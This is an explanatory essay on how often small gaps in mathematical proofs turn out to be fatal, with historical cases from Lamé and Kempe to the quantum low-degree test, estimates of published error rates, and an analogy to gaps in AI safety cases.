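# How Often Small Gaps in Rigorous Arguments Prove Fatal, and What This Means for Safety Cases

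## What is a gap in a rigorous argument, and when is it fatal?

In a rigorous argument, such as a mathematical proof, each statement follows from the ones before it. A gap is a place where the stated reasons do not establish the next statement. Almost every published proof has gaps, but most are deliberate and harmless because an expert reader can fill them in. Occasionally a gap hides a false step, in which case the proof fails and the result itself may be wrong.

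Mathematicians have left a long but patchy record of such failures that is now useful outside mathematics. Developers of hazardous systems, including companies that build advanced AI, defend their products with structured arguments, and they too pass quickly over steps they consider routine. If one of those steps is false, the consequences may be much worse than a correction in a journal.

### Why proofs leave steps out

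A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A lemma is a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. A proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, or from earlier theorems, and reaches its conclusion by logical steps.

Few published proofs spell out all of those steps. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 people, nearly all editors of mathematics journals, and attributes the omissions to the need to communicate, because a proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, describe another source of omissions, the habit of "splicing", in which an author cites a known theorem and leaves readers to check that its conditions hold.

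It is hard to specify which steps an author may omit from a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* strictly defines a gap as any line that does not follow from earlier lines by an explicitly stated rule of a formal system. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, objects that this definition finds gaps in proofs that mathematicians regard as complete. A looser test, which requires only that some formal derivation exist, is far too permissive, because it would accept a proof that states the axioms and then, in the next line, a deep theorem about prime numbers. In practice, mathematicians omit routine steps, meaning steps that an author or reviewer judges correct without working them out in full. Which steps count as routine depends on who is judging, and Hamami finds no precise meaning for the term.

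### Formalisation

Formalisation removes that judgement from the checking. Someone rewrites the proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, and the program checks every logical step. The writer can't skip a step by saying "it is easy to see that", and has to supply it or use a lemma that has already passed the check.

Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one used to be slow, specialised work, and Hamami wrote in 2014 that it was almost never routine. AI has changed that. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that formalise research papers at scale.

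A proof assistant checks a proof against a formal statement, which may itself be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses the word misformalisation for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. This can happen because someone translated a clear sentence badly, or because the original text lacks detail or does not say what its author meant.

### Deliberate gaps and unnoticed ones

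In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis classified gaps by what the author had done, and Hamami and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both build on his scheme. An author leaves an *enthymematic* gap by working out a chain of steps but not writing all of it down. Hamami treats this as only a failure of communication, since the author has done the work and readers can reconstruct it from common knowledge. An author leaves an *untraversed* gap by never trying to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones. An *inferential* gap is an outright mistake, because the chain of steps the author has in mind is not a proof.

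Fallis also argued that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with universally untraversed gaps, which no mathematician has ever bridged. He conceded that undeniable cases are hard to cite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work by Line Andersen supports his claim. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing and found, in Greiffenhagen's summary, that referees typically do not check every detail but look closely at results that seem surprising or suspicious. A gap can therefore remain untraversed when the author and the referee both skip a step because it looks safe.

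Readers usually cannot tell these cases apart from the text. The phrase "it follows that" may stand for an afternoon of careful work, a guess, or an error. An acceptable gap is therefore one that competent readers believe they could fill, and they can be wrong. What they accept also changes over time. Hamami notes that readers of Euclid let him read facts off a diagram for about two thousand years, but modern mathematicians count those steps as gaps.

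### Four grades of severity

Fallis's scheme concerns the author's conduct. The damage a gap does to the result is a separate matter, and it comes in four grades.

| Grade | What is wrong | What mends it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The wording is off, or a trivial condition is missing; the intended claim stands | Rewording |
| Repairable gap | The stated reasons fall short | Extra work by the argument's own method |
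| Fatal to the proof | The argument's own method cannot close the gap | A different proof; until one exists, the claim is open |
| Fatal to the claim | The gap hides the fact that the claim is false | Nothing; the author has to withdraw or change the claim |

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) lists the slips its compilers found while translating theorems from that journal, one of the best in mathematics, for a proof assistant. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false as printed for n = 2 and needs the condition n ≥ 3. An inequality by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail at T = 1, so the statement needs T > 1. The compilers call essentially all of the slips trivial.

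The boundary between a slip and a gap is less tidy than the table suggests. *Paper2Lean* reports a 2003 theorem whose proof assumes "by hypothesis" that the distance between successive approximations shrinks to zero, but the theorem's statement contains no such hypothesis. If the 2003 authors meant to include it, they made a slip. If they thought it followed from their other assumptions, the proof has a gap, and *Paper2Lean* does not establish whether it can be closed.

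A gap can be fatal to a proof even when the claim is true. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in his own paper while reading the galley proofs, after the referee had missed it, and withdrew the paper. Someone else proved the result two years later. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern says he thinks such cases are much more common than those where the claim turns out to be false, though he describes his evidence as anecdotal. A gap that is fatal to the claim is also fatal to the proof, so anyone who counts fatal gaps has to say whether they mean fatal to the proof or to the claim.

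### Lamé's proof of 1847

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for any whole number n greater than 2 there are no positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved it. Lenstra (1979), in *Euclidean Number Fields 1*, sets out the argument. Lamé took n to be an odd prime, which was known to be enough. He brought in a complex number ζ, different from 1, with ζⁿ = 1, and worked with sums of whole-number multiples of its powers. In this larger number system the left side of the equation splits into n factors:

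(x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζⁿ⁻¹y) = zⁿ

Lamé then applied a principle from ordinary arithmetic: if two numbers have no common factor and their product is an n-th power, each is an n-th power. For positive whole numbers this follows from unique factorisation, the fact that a number such as 12 breaks into primes in only one way (2 × 2 × 3). From there he concluded that the equation forces x, y or z to be zero.

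Joseph Liouville, who spoke next, said that Lamé seemed to be assuming unique factorisation for the new numbers, and asked whether this left a gap to fill. A simpler system, the numbers a + b√−5 where a and b are integers, shows what can go wrong. In this system, (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) = 9 = 3². The two factors share no divisor except 1 and −1, and their product is a square, but neither factor is a square or minus a square.

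Two weeks later Pierre Wantzel tried to close the gap with a form of division with remainder. He worked through small cases and wrote that one easily sees ("on voit facilement") that the same method works for every n. The method requires a certain quantity to stay below 1 whenever the variables in it lie between 0 and 1. This already fails for n = 4, where the quantity is v² + w², which is 1.62 when v and w are both 0.9. That gap is repairable, because rounding to the nearest whole number keeps v and w at most ½ in size, and the sum is then at most ½. But the gap is fatal to the claim about every n, because unique factorisation first fails at the prime exponent 23.

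Lamé's proof also mishandled units, which are numbers that divide 1, such as −1. Liouville raised this fault too. The numbers −4 and −9 have no common factor except units, and their product is 6², but neither is the square of a whole number; each is a square times −1. Lamé's system has many units, and his proof relied on divisibility by one of them, ζ + ζ⁻¹, which divides everything because it is a unit. Lenstra observes that this invalidates the argument even if one grants unique factorisation.

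In Germany Ernst Kummer had already settled the question that Liouville asked. Kummer, in *Extract from a letter from E. E. Kummer to Joseph Liouville*, wrote on 28 April 1847 that unique factorisation does not hold in general, but that one can salvage it with a new kind of number, which he called ideal. Conrad, in *Fermat's Last Theorem for Regular Primes*, gives a modern version. Ideals are certain sets of numbers, and they do factor uniquely. When the exponent p divides none of x, y and z, each factor in Lamé's equation corresponds to the p-th power of an ideal. Getting back from ideals to numbers requires that p not divide the class number, which measures how far the system is from unique factorisation. Primes that meet this condition are called regular, and for them

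x + ζy = u·tᵖ

where t is a number in the system and u is a unit. This is Lamé's step with the unit put back. At 23 the class number is 3, so Kummer's theorem covers that exponent although unique factorisation fails there. It covers every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

The gap in Lamé's proof was fatal. His plan of factorising and comparing powers was still usable, but mathematicians needed a new theory to carry it out, and that theory worked only for some exponents. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents in the 1990s, after fixing a gap in his own first proof.

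Kummer made a related mistake himself. According to Conrad, Kummer at first thought he had also ruled out solutions in the larger number system, but he had assumed that his numbers had no common factors, an assumption that makes no sense without unique factorisation. David Hilbert patched the argument, so the gap was repairable. Edwards adds in *The background of Kummer's proof* that the theory of ideal numbers contained a serious flaw that nobody corrected for ten years.

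### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and evidence on which the lowest claims rest. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study a case about AI and cyberattacks. A five-line version of it, with hypothetical evidence and a hypothetical defeater, might run:

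1. Claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Argument: the system could add to the risk only by helping people with conventional attacks or by making new kinds of attack possible, and it does neither.
3. Sub-claim: it gives attackers no real help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards.
4. Evidence: in a trial, testers who had the system did no better at hacking tasks than testers who did not.
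5. Defeater: the testers had two days to learn how to use the system, and a determined attacker would have months.

The word "only" in line 2 is a likely place for a gap. A reader will probably accept it at once, but if there is another route to harm, lines 3 to 5 don't address it. The step from line 4 to line 3 may also contain a gap, and here the comparison with mathematics weakens. A proof's steps are deductive, so an author can in principle close every gap completely. A trial supports a conclusion about attackers in general without entailing it, so some doubt remains however carefully the developer writes the case.

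The four grades still apply. A badly worded claim is a slip, and a longer trial might close the gap that line 5 points to. If the system does help attackers, this argument cannot be repaired, but a different one may still support the top claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish an inability argument (the system cannot cause the harm) from a control argument (it could, but safeguards prevent it). If the safeguards fail as well and the risk is in fact unacceptable, the gap was fatal to the claim.

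### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

"How often are proofs wrong?" can be a question about any of three quantities:

- the chance that a paper contains an error;
- the chance that a known error is fatal;
- the chance that a gap judged minor is fatal.

These rates can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 400 of 1,000 papers contain an error, so the chance of an error is 40%. Readers find 100 errors, 20 of which are fatal to the proof, so a known error is fatal 20% of the time. Referees of the same papers passed 5,000 gaps as minor, and 10 of those gaps, or 0.2%, are fatal. Because each paper has five such gaps on average, up to 1% of the papers could contain a fatal one.

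Estimates of the chance that a paper contains an error are the most alarming and the least relevant to safety. Greiffenhagen repeats an editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, but those flaws may include misprints and missing conditions like Bhargava's.

Known errors are a skewed sample of all errors. Greiffenhagen's editors say that people usually find mistakes when they try to use a result, so errors in papers that nobody uses tend to stay hidden. It is not obvious in which direction this skews the sample.

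A reviewer who finds a step that looks routine must decide whether to spend a week checking it. That decision depends on how likely a gap judged minor is to be fatal. The share of known errors that prove fatal is a poor guide, since nobody has yet shown that this step is an error. Editors' impressions are not enough to answer the question either. Editors told Greiffenhagen that mistakes which invalidate a result are rare, but one also remarked that mistakes must be where the author cannot see them, and a mistake is easy to miss in a step that everyone finds obvious. Even a referee who notices a gap may be unable to judge its severity, as when one wrote in a report, "I don't know how serious it is."

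This is also the least measured of the three. To estimate it, someone would have to list the gaps that reviewers passed as minor in a set of proofs and then work out every one. Referees don't usually keep such lists. Formalisation comes closest to doing this, because whoever formalises a proof has to fill all of its gaps, including the ones everyone else skipped.

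## What happened when gaps were found in well-known proofs?

Liouville questioned Lamé's proof minutes after hearing it. Mathematicians have accepted other faulty proofs for years or decades, and have built further results on some of them. In each of the four cases below, the faulty step closely resembled one that works, which largely explains why people accepted it.

### Kempe and the four-colour theorem

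The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours (Hales, 2013, *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*). Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879.

Kempe knew that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, took one with as few countries as possible, and removed one such country, X, from it. The remaining map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. If the neighbours of X use at most three of them, X can take a fourth. Kempe still had to deal with the case where the neighbours use all four.

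Kempe's proof relied on swapping two colours in part of the map. A red country and all the countries that can be reached from it by stepping only between red and green countries form what is now called a Kempe chain. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, because any country outside the chain that borders it is blue or yellow.

The proof is correct for the case where X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If the red–green chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the green one, swapping the chain's colours turns the red neighbour green, and X can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, the chain and X form a closed loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour can't cross that loop, so swapping its colours turns the blue neighbour yellow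 without changing the yellow one, and X can be blue.

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Call the neighbours, in order, A (blue), B (red), C (yellow), D (green) and E (red). If the blue–yellow chain from A does not reach C, or the blue–green chain from A does not reach D, swapping the two colours in that chain frees blue. Otherwise, the blue–yellow chain from A to C separates B from D, so Kempe swapped red and green in B's chain, which turns B green. The blue–green chain from A to D separates E from C, so he also swapped red and yellow in E's chain, which turns E yellow. After both swaps, no neighbour should be red.

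Either swap is sound alone. But both fences contain blue countries, so they can cross at one, and the first swap may then recolour part of the second fence. A map of nine countries is enough to show this:

| Country | Colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A | blue | X, B, E, P, Q |
| B | red | X, A, C, P |
| C | yellow | X, B, D, P, R |
| D | green | X, C, E, Q, R |
| E | red | X, A, D, Q |
| P | green | A, B, C, Q, R |
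| Q | yellow | A, D, E, P, R |
| R | blue | C, D, P, Q |

The fences are A–Q–R–C and A–P–R–D, and they cross at R. B's red–green chain consists of B and P, so the first swap makes B green and P red, which breaks the second fence at P. E's red–yellow chain, which used to contain only E and Q, now runs through P to C. Swapping it turns C red, so X still has all four colours around it. Doing the swaps in the other order turns D red instead, and doing both at once makes P and Q both red, although they share a border.

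Percy Heawood refuted Kempe's proof in 1890 with a map of only 25 countries on which the double swap fails. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) reports that the proof had stood for 11 years, as did a different faulty proof that Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880. A reader could easily miss the fault in Kempe's proof after seeing the swap work in the four-neighbour case, because each of the two later swaps was justified on its own and only their combination was not.

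Heawood's map refuted the method but left the theorem open, because the map can be coloured with four colours. So can the nine-country map, with A and D blue, B, E and R red, C and Q yellow, and P and X green. Heawood also used the method to prove a weaker theorem, that every map can be coloured with five colours. The only difficult case is a country whose five neighbours have five different colours, and a single swap resolves it.

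The gap was fatal to the proof, because Kempe could not fix it and nobody else has made two swaps suffice. The claim remained unproved for 86 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 and, as Brent notes, used some of Kempe's ideas. In effect, they replaced his five-neighbour case with 1,834 more complicated arrangements of countries and had a computer check each one, which took about 1,200 hours by Hales's account. Their proof also had minor errors, which they corrected in a 1989 book.

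### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Wiles approached Fermat's Last Theorem through elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Gerhard Frey and Kenneth Ribet had shown that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve of a type called semistable that is not modular. A curve is modular if it matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function of a complex variable. Proving that every semistable curve is modular would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, during three days of lectures at Cambridge.

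Wiles's strategy compared two algebraic objects. One, usually written R, describes all the number-theoretic data that could come from a curve of the right kind. The other, T, describes the data that do come from modular forms. If R and T are the same, the curves are modular. Wiles had reduced this to proving that the number of elements in a certain finite group, the Selmer group, is no larger than a number computed from modular forms.

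Wiles's argument for that upper bound failed. Matthias Flach had already used a technique due to Victor Kolyvagin to prove something close to it, that multiplying any element of the group by a certain number gives zero. But this does not limit how many elements the group has. If 5x = 0 for every x, for example, the group may have 5 elements, or 25, or 125. Wiles thought he had extended the Kolyvagin–Flach method to bound the size of the group, but his construction did not prove the bound.

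The method had a good record on related problems. Wiles had also tested his version on an expert, his Princeton colleague Nick Katz, who attended a course of lectures on it in early 1993 and saw nothing wrong. Brent records that Katz found the gap when he later refereed the manuscript, and the faulty version was never published. Anthropic, an AI company that published a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 2026, says the crucial question came about two months into the checking.

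The repair took a year. Wiles worked alone before bringing in Richard Taylor, his former student, and in September 1994 the two were close to giving up. While trying to work out why the Kolyvagin–Flach method failed, Wiles saw that it supplied what was missing from an approach based on Iwasawa theory, which he had dropped three years earlier. Iwasawa theory studies how groups like the Selmer group change along an infinite sequence of number systems. In the final argument, Taylor and Wiles enlarge the problem by adding carefully chosen prime numbers and compare R and T as those primes vary. This shows that R and T agree in a basic case, and Wiles's inequality then extends the result to the remaining cases.

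Whether this gap was fatal depends on what counts as the argument. The Kolyvagin–Flach method never gave the bound, so the gap was fatal to the proof of that step. The plan around that step remained almost unchanged, so someone judging only the plan could fairly call the gap repairable. "Fatal to the proof" is the better description of the 1993 manuscript, because the repair required a different method and for a year nobody knew whether one existed. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 as two papers, and by 2001 other mathematicians had extended it to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers.

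### The quantum low-degree test

The third case comes from theoretical computer science, where one faulty theorem undermined a series of later ones. It involves interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions two or more very powerful provers who cannot talk to each other. *MIP* = RE Redux* (Fortnow, 2020) compares the provers to suspects in separate interrogation rooms. In the quantum version, the provers share entangled particles, which lets them coordinate their answers in ways that no advance plan could match.

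Many such protocols rely on a low-degree test. The provers are supposed to answer from a single polynomial of degree at most d in m variables, with values in a finite number system of q elements. The verifier picks a random plane and a random point on it, asks one prover for the polynomial restricted to the plane and another for its value at the point, and accepts if the answers agree. The test is sound if provers who nearly always pass must be using one low-degree polynomial.

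*Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate* (Vidick, 2013) gave a proof that the low-degree test stays sound when three provers share entanglement. If the provers fail the test with probability ε, their answers match a low-degree polynomial except with a probability that depends only on ε, provided the field size q is large enough. The later applications needed this bound because it does not grow with the number of variables m.

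The proof builds up from lines to planes to larger spaces, and each stage adds some error. Vidick used a step called consolidation to stop these errors accumulating. In the classical proof, this works because two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree. With d = 10 and q = 1,009, they agree on at most 1% of points, so a polynomial that roughly fits the provers' answers has to fit them very well. But entangled provers answer by making quantum measurements, which can be wrong by any small amount. Vidick pointed out this difference himself and added a correction procedure. Where a measurement did badly, he applied the whole analysis again to the part of the quantum state responsible.

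That recursion was the mistake. *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains that each correction invokes further corrections with larger errors, until the error is too large for the theorem to apply.

Vidick saw consolidation as more than routine, calling it a key step and one of his main technical contributions. Its outline was familiar, because nearly every classical analysis of the test contained a version of it. Later researchers followed routine practice in citing the theorem and building on it, a habit that Frans and Kosolosky call splicing. The proof appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. The error came to light in 2020, after five researchers, including Vidick, had posted a proof of MIP* = RE. MIP* = RE means that a verifier questioning two entangled provers can confirm any true statement of the form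 "this program eventually halts", although no algorithm can decide in general which programs halt. The result also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a well-known conjecture in pure mathematics.

The five disclosed the error and a way around it in September 2020. Their replacement test limits a polynomial's degree in each variable separately, whereas the original limits its total degree. (The polynomial x³y³ has degree 3 in each variable and total degree 6.) In the main part of the new test, the verifier asks about lines parallel to the coordinate axes instead of planes.

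This test is weaker, as a simple example from Ji and colleagues shows. Suppose the provers use the polynomial x₁ᵈ⁺¹, whose degree is one too high. It is constant along every axis-parallel line except those in the x₁ direction, so the verifier can catch them in only one of the m directions. With 100 variables they pass at least 99% of the time, yet their answers disagree almost everywhere with every polynomial the test allows. Any error bound for this test must therefore grow with m. Once Ji and colleagues accepted that growth, they no longer needed consolidation, and the other techniques from the earlier papers worked. Lu, Deng and colleagues later used AI agents to formalise the new theorem (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, 2026).

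Whether a dependent result survived came down to whether it could tolerate a bound that grows with m:

| Result that relied on the faulty theorem | What happened to it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating the best score in certain three-prover games is NP-hard (2013) | Proof invalid, claim open | Fatal to the proof |
| A similar hardness result for two provers (2018) | Proof invalid, claim open | Fatal to the proof |
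| Short protocols for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP (2018) | Proof invalid, claim open; one component recovered | Fatal to the proof |
| Two entangled provers can handle NEEXP, a class of extremely hard problems (2019) | Recovered with the weaker test | Repairable |
| MIP* = RE (2020) | Recovered with the weaker test | Repairable |

The two recovered results allow long messages between verifier and provers, which makes it possible to compensate for the weaker test. The other three are "scaled-down" results, in which questions and answers must be very short. In an *Erratum* (2020), Vidick states that the mistake invalidates the proofs of his main hardness results, that the weaker test partly recovers some of the affected work, and that the original theorem remains open.

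The QMA result had not been recovered by late 2026. Natarajan and Nirkhe (2024), in *The status of the quantum PCP conjecture (games version)*, found a second, unrelated error in it, so repairing the test would not be enough to restore it. Mančinska, Spaas and Spirig (2025), in *Gap-preserving reductions and RE-completeness of independent set games*, still describe shrinking both questions and answers to manageable size as a major open problem. In October 2026, Fu, Yu and Zhao proved in *Quantum Soundness of a Total-Degree Line-versus-Point Test* that a test of total degree is sound against entangled provers, but their error bound grows with m.

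The replacement test also includes questions about diagonal lines, which someone might easily have dropped as redundant. In 2020, Ji and colleagues asked whether these questions were necessary. They knew of only one tiny case (m = 2, d = 2, q = 4) that required them. *The Low-Individual-Degree Test Without the Diagonal-Lines Test Is Not Quantum-Sound* (2026) gives a counterexample to the shortened test and sketches how to extend the counterexample to more variables, higher degrees and every possible q.

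### Baker's argument about entire functions

An entire function is a function of a complex variable that has a derivative everywhere. It is transcendental if it is not a polynomial, as with the exponential function eᶻ. Let U and V be two regions of the plane that don't overlap and have no holes, and consider the set of points that a transcendental entire function sends into U and the set it sends into V. Must at least one of these sets be in separate pieces?

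For eᶻ the answer is yes. The set of points sent into U is in one piece only if U contains 0, a value the function never takes. U and V do not overlap, so at most one of them contains 0.

In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about applying a transcendental entire function repeatedly. The theorem was that the plane cannot contain two separate regions that each consist of exactly the points the function sends into that region. His proof relied on the claim that if two regions without holes do not overlap, then for at least one of them, the points the function sends into it form more than one piece. Other mathematicians reused the argument in generalisations. Julien Duval eventually noticed a flaw in it, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the flaw cannot be repaired, because the claim is false. For the function eᶻ + z, there are infinitely many non-overlapping regions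 without holes, and the points sent into any one of them form a single piece. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, quotes their abstract in a list of published proofs that failed.

The refutation came 48 years after Baker's paper. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith write that Baker answered the question only implicitly, which probably helped the mistake last. Readers are more likely to test a lemma on examples when it is stated on its own line than when it is inside the proof of something else, and this claim holds for the first function most people would test. Many of the original results survive for functions like eᶻ that have only finitely many singular values (values near which the function cannot be inverted cleanly), but eᶻ + z has infinitely many.

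Baker's case needs two grades, one for the claim his argument assumed and one for the theorem he set out to prove. The gap was fatal to the assumed claim, which is false. It was also fatal to his proof of the theorem, but the counterexample doesn't show that the theorem itself is wrong.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

All four gaps were fatal to at least one proof, and one was also fatal to a claim. This doesn't show that gaps are usually fatal, because mathematicians don't retell cases in which a referee noticed a gap and two more lines fixed it.

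The distortion can be large. Suppose mathematicians find 1,000 gaps, of which 100 are fatal to a proof and 900 are repairable, and that one in five of the fatal gaps becomes famous but only one in 300 of the repairable ones does. Someone who collects the famous cases will then have 20 fatal gaps and 3 repairable ones, and will estimate that 87% of gaps are fatal, when the true share is 10%. Correcting that estimate would require knowing how likely each kind of gap is to become famous, which nobody has measured.

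Stories with good endings also spread more easily. Kempe's theorem turned out to be true, Wiles got his proof, and MIP* = RE survived. Brent, who chose his cases to be instructive, discusses Wiles alongside Henri Poincaré, who won a prize in 1889 with a paper whose main result was wrong and discovered chaos while correcting it. Semyon Alesker's case is told much less often. In 2007 he retracted a theorem he had published eight years earlier in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and Bernstein quotes him: "We do not know if Theorem A is true". A collection that favours happy endings will overstate how often a claim survives the failure of its proof. Favouring spectacular refutations has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

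Important theorems also attract more scrutiny. Several experts worked through Wiles's manuscript because the whole field was waiting for it. By contrast, Mladen Vassilev-Missana published a false identity about prime numbers in a refereed journal in 2016. Evaluating both sides at s = 2 would have revealed the error, since the left side, in the form Brent uses, is about 1.216 and the right side is about 1.223. Brent found the error in 2021, and only because another author had used the identity in a supposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and sent him the manuscript.

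Bernstein objects that the best-known lists consist mainly of old examples, which can make readers think the problem has gone away. He compiled his own list partly to include recent ones. But even a longer list of failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the proofs that people checked and found sound. To estimate a rate, someone would have to pick a sample of proofs before knowing which of them would fail.

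## How often do published proofs contain serious errors?

Nobody has yet published the results of checking every proof in a random sample. Several people have done similar counts, and their figures range from well below 1% of papers to nearly all of them, mostly because they differed in what they counted as an error and how hard they looked.

### George Bergman's reviews

The best-known figure comes from the work of one unusually careful reader, George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, who reviewed 84 papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) found that 28 of these reviews, a third, reported a serious error. In 11 of those 28 papers, a stated result was false.

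Lamport defines an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. He excludes misprints and easily corrected mistakes. The errors were fatal in the 11 papers whose results were false. The other 17 papers are harder to grade, because Lamport doesn't record whether anyone repaired them.

Lamport made part of this count twice, about 25 years apart. The first time, he read the 51 reviews that Bergman had written by then and counted 17 that reported errors. The second time, he couldn't decide about one review and classed it as reporting no error so that the total would again be 17. Two of the 51 papers only corrected errors that Bergman had reported earlier. Excluding them raises the rate slightly, to 17 in 49.

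Eight of those 17 papers contained false results. Two of the eight did so because they relied on two other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Two original mistakes therefore account for four of the 17 faulty papers, so there were fewer independent mistakes than faulty papers.

All 84 papers came from Bergman's own area, mainly ring theory, and were not a random sample. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should differ much. Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, suggests that they might, because in some fields a typical paper combines many existing theorems, and its proof fails if any one of them is wrong. He also points out that Lamport published no list of the errors, so anyone who doubts the count has to redo it.

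Other experienced readers have given similar figures, but only as impressions. Gwern repeats a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results are true but the proofs are "perhaps half the time plain wrong". A specialist in classical relativistic dynamics estimates in the *Comment on Phys. Rev. D 60 084017 "Classical self-force" by F. Rohrlich* that a third to a half of papers have potentially invalidating errors. He thinks mathematics is much more reliable than his own area of physics.

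### Corrections, withdrawals and retractions

Published corrections suggest a very different rate. Joseph Grcar counted them in 2013, and according to Bernstein, his figures imply that well below 1% of papers in almost every field of mathematics had received one.

Both figures can be right, because a correction appears only if someone notices an error and someone then publishes the correction. If a third of all papers have a serious error and 0.5% of all papers receive a correction, then at most one in 67 papers with a serious error receives one. That rate is low but possible if most papers have few careful readers. If only 5% of papers had a serious error, one in ten of those could receive a correction, which also fits Grcar's count.

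Some errors also go uncorrected after someone finds them. Cain (2007) complained in *Reliable Research Literature* that some editors do nothing when readers report serious errors, or obstruct the corrections. Grcar blamed a culture of perfection that discourages mathematicians from discussing mistakes, and he saw no reason to think that they make fewer mistakes than other researchers. Bernstein replied that there is an obvious reason to expect fewer, since pure logic can in principle settle whether a complete proof is correct. He added that Grcar's few examples of suppressed errors don't establish a general pattern.

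Errors in published proofs can be slow to surface. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, had two known errors in about 60 papers, and that one of the errors took a quarter of a century to confirm. For most of his career, a count of his known errors would therefore have been lower.

Withdrawals from arXiv, where many mathematicians and scientists post papers before journals publish them, give another minimum for the rate of serious errors. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers from an archive of about 2.6 million and used an AI model to sort the withdrawal comments by reason. The most common reason, with 6,018 cases, was a critical error such as a false lemma or a flawed experiment. Those cases make up about 0.2% of the archive, across all subjects.

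Rao and colleagues also report much higher withdrawal rates for some subjects, including 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry, but do not explain what denominators they used. These rates are hard to reconcile with a rate of about 0.5% for the whole archive. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a later search that returned about 2,600 withdrawn papers across all mathematics categories. The comments are also too vague to grade most of the errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that only 2,190 of the 6,018 clearly state what was wrong.

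Journal retractions are even less useful for estimating how often proofs fail. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions across all fields and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi. The reasons for retraction include plagiarism and other misconduct. A single incident accounts for 98.3% of retractions at the computing society ACM. The eighty-fold difference between Elsevier and Hindawi probably reflects their policies and fraud more than how often their authors make reasoning errors.

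### Counts made by AI

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers on arXiv. The paper reports error rates of 11.4% in dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 6.1% in category theory and 3.6% in geometric topology.

The abstract on Rivin's arXiv page has different numbers for two of these fields:

| Field | In the paper | In the online abstract |
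|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 9.6% of 23,761 | 9.6% of 23,761 |
| Geometric topology | 3.6% of 446 | 6.5% of 13,209 |
| Category theory | 6.1% of 3,720 | 0% of 93 |

The arXiv page lists only one version, so there is no later text to check the figures against. Neither set of figures looks final, because the online abstract has the larger sample for geometric topology and the paper has the larger one for category theory. The paper also gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the samples in its results table add up to 48,996.

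What Rivin counts as an error is a bigger problem. His system works out its own proof and compares it with the paper's. He lists seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the system rated only two of them "paper wrong, model correct". It rated four "both wrong", so its own proofs had failed too, and one "incomplete", which describes almost every published proof.

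Rivin also reports no false-alarm rate, so the share of papers that are flawed can't be calculated from the share flagged. Suppose the system catches 60% of flawed papers. If it never flags a sound paper, the 11.4% flagged in dynamical systems implies that 19% of papers there are flawed. If it wrongly flags 8% of sound papers, about 6.5% are flawed. If it wrongly flags 11.4% of sound papers, the result would be the same even if every paper were sound.

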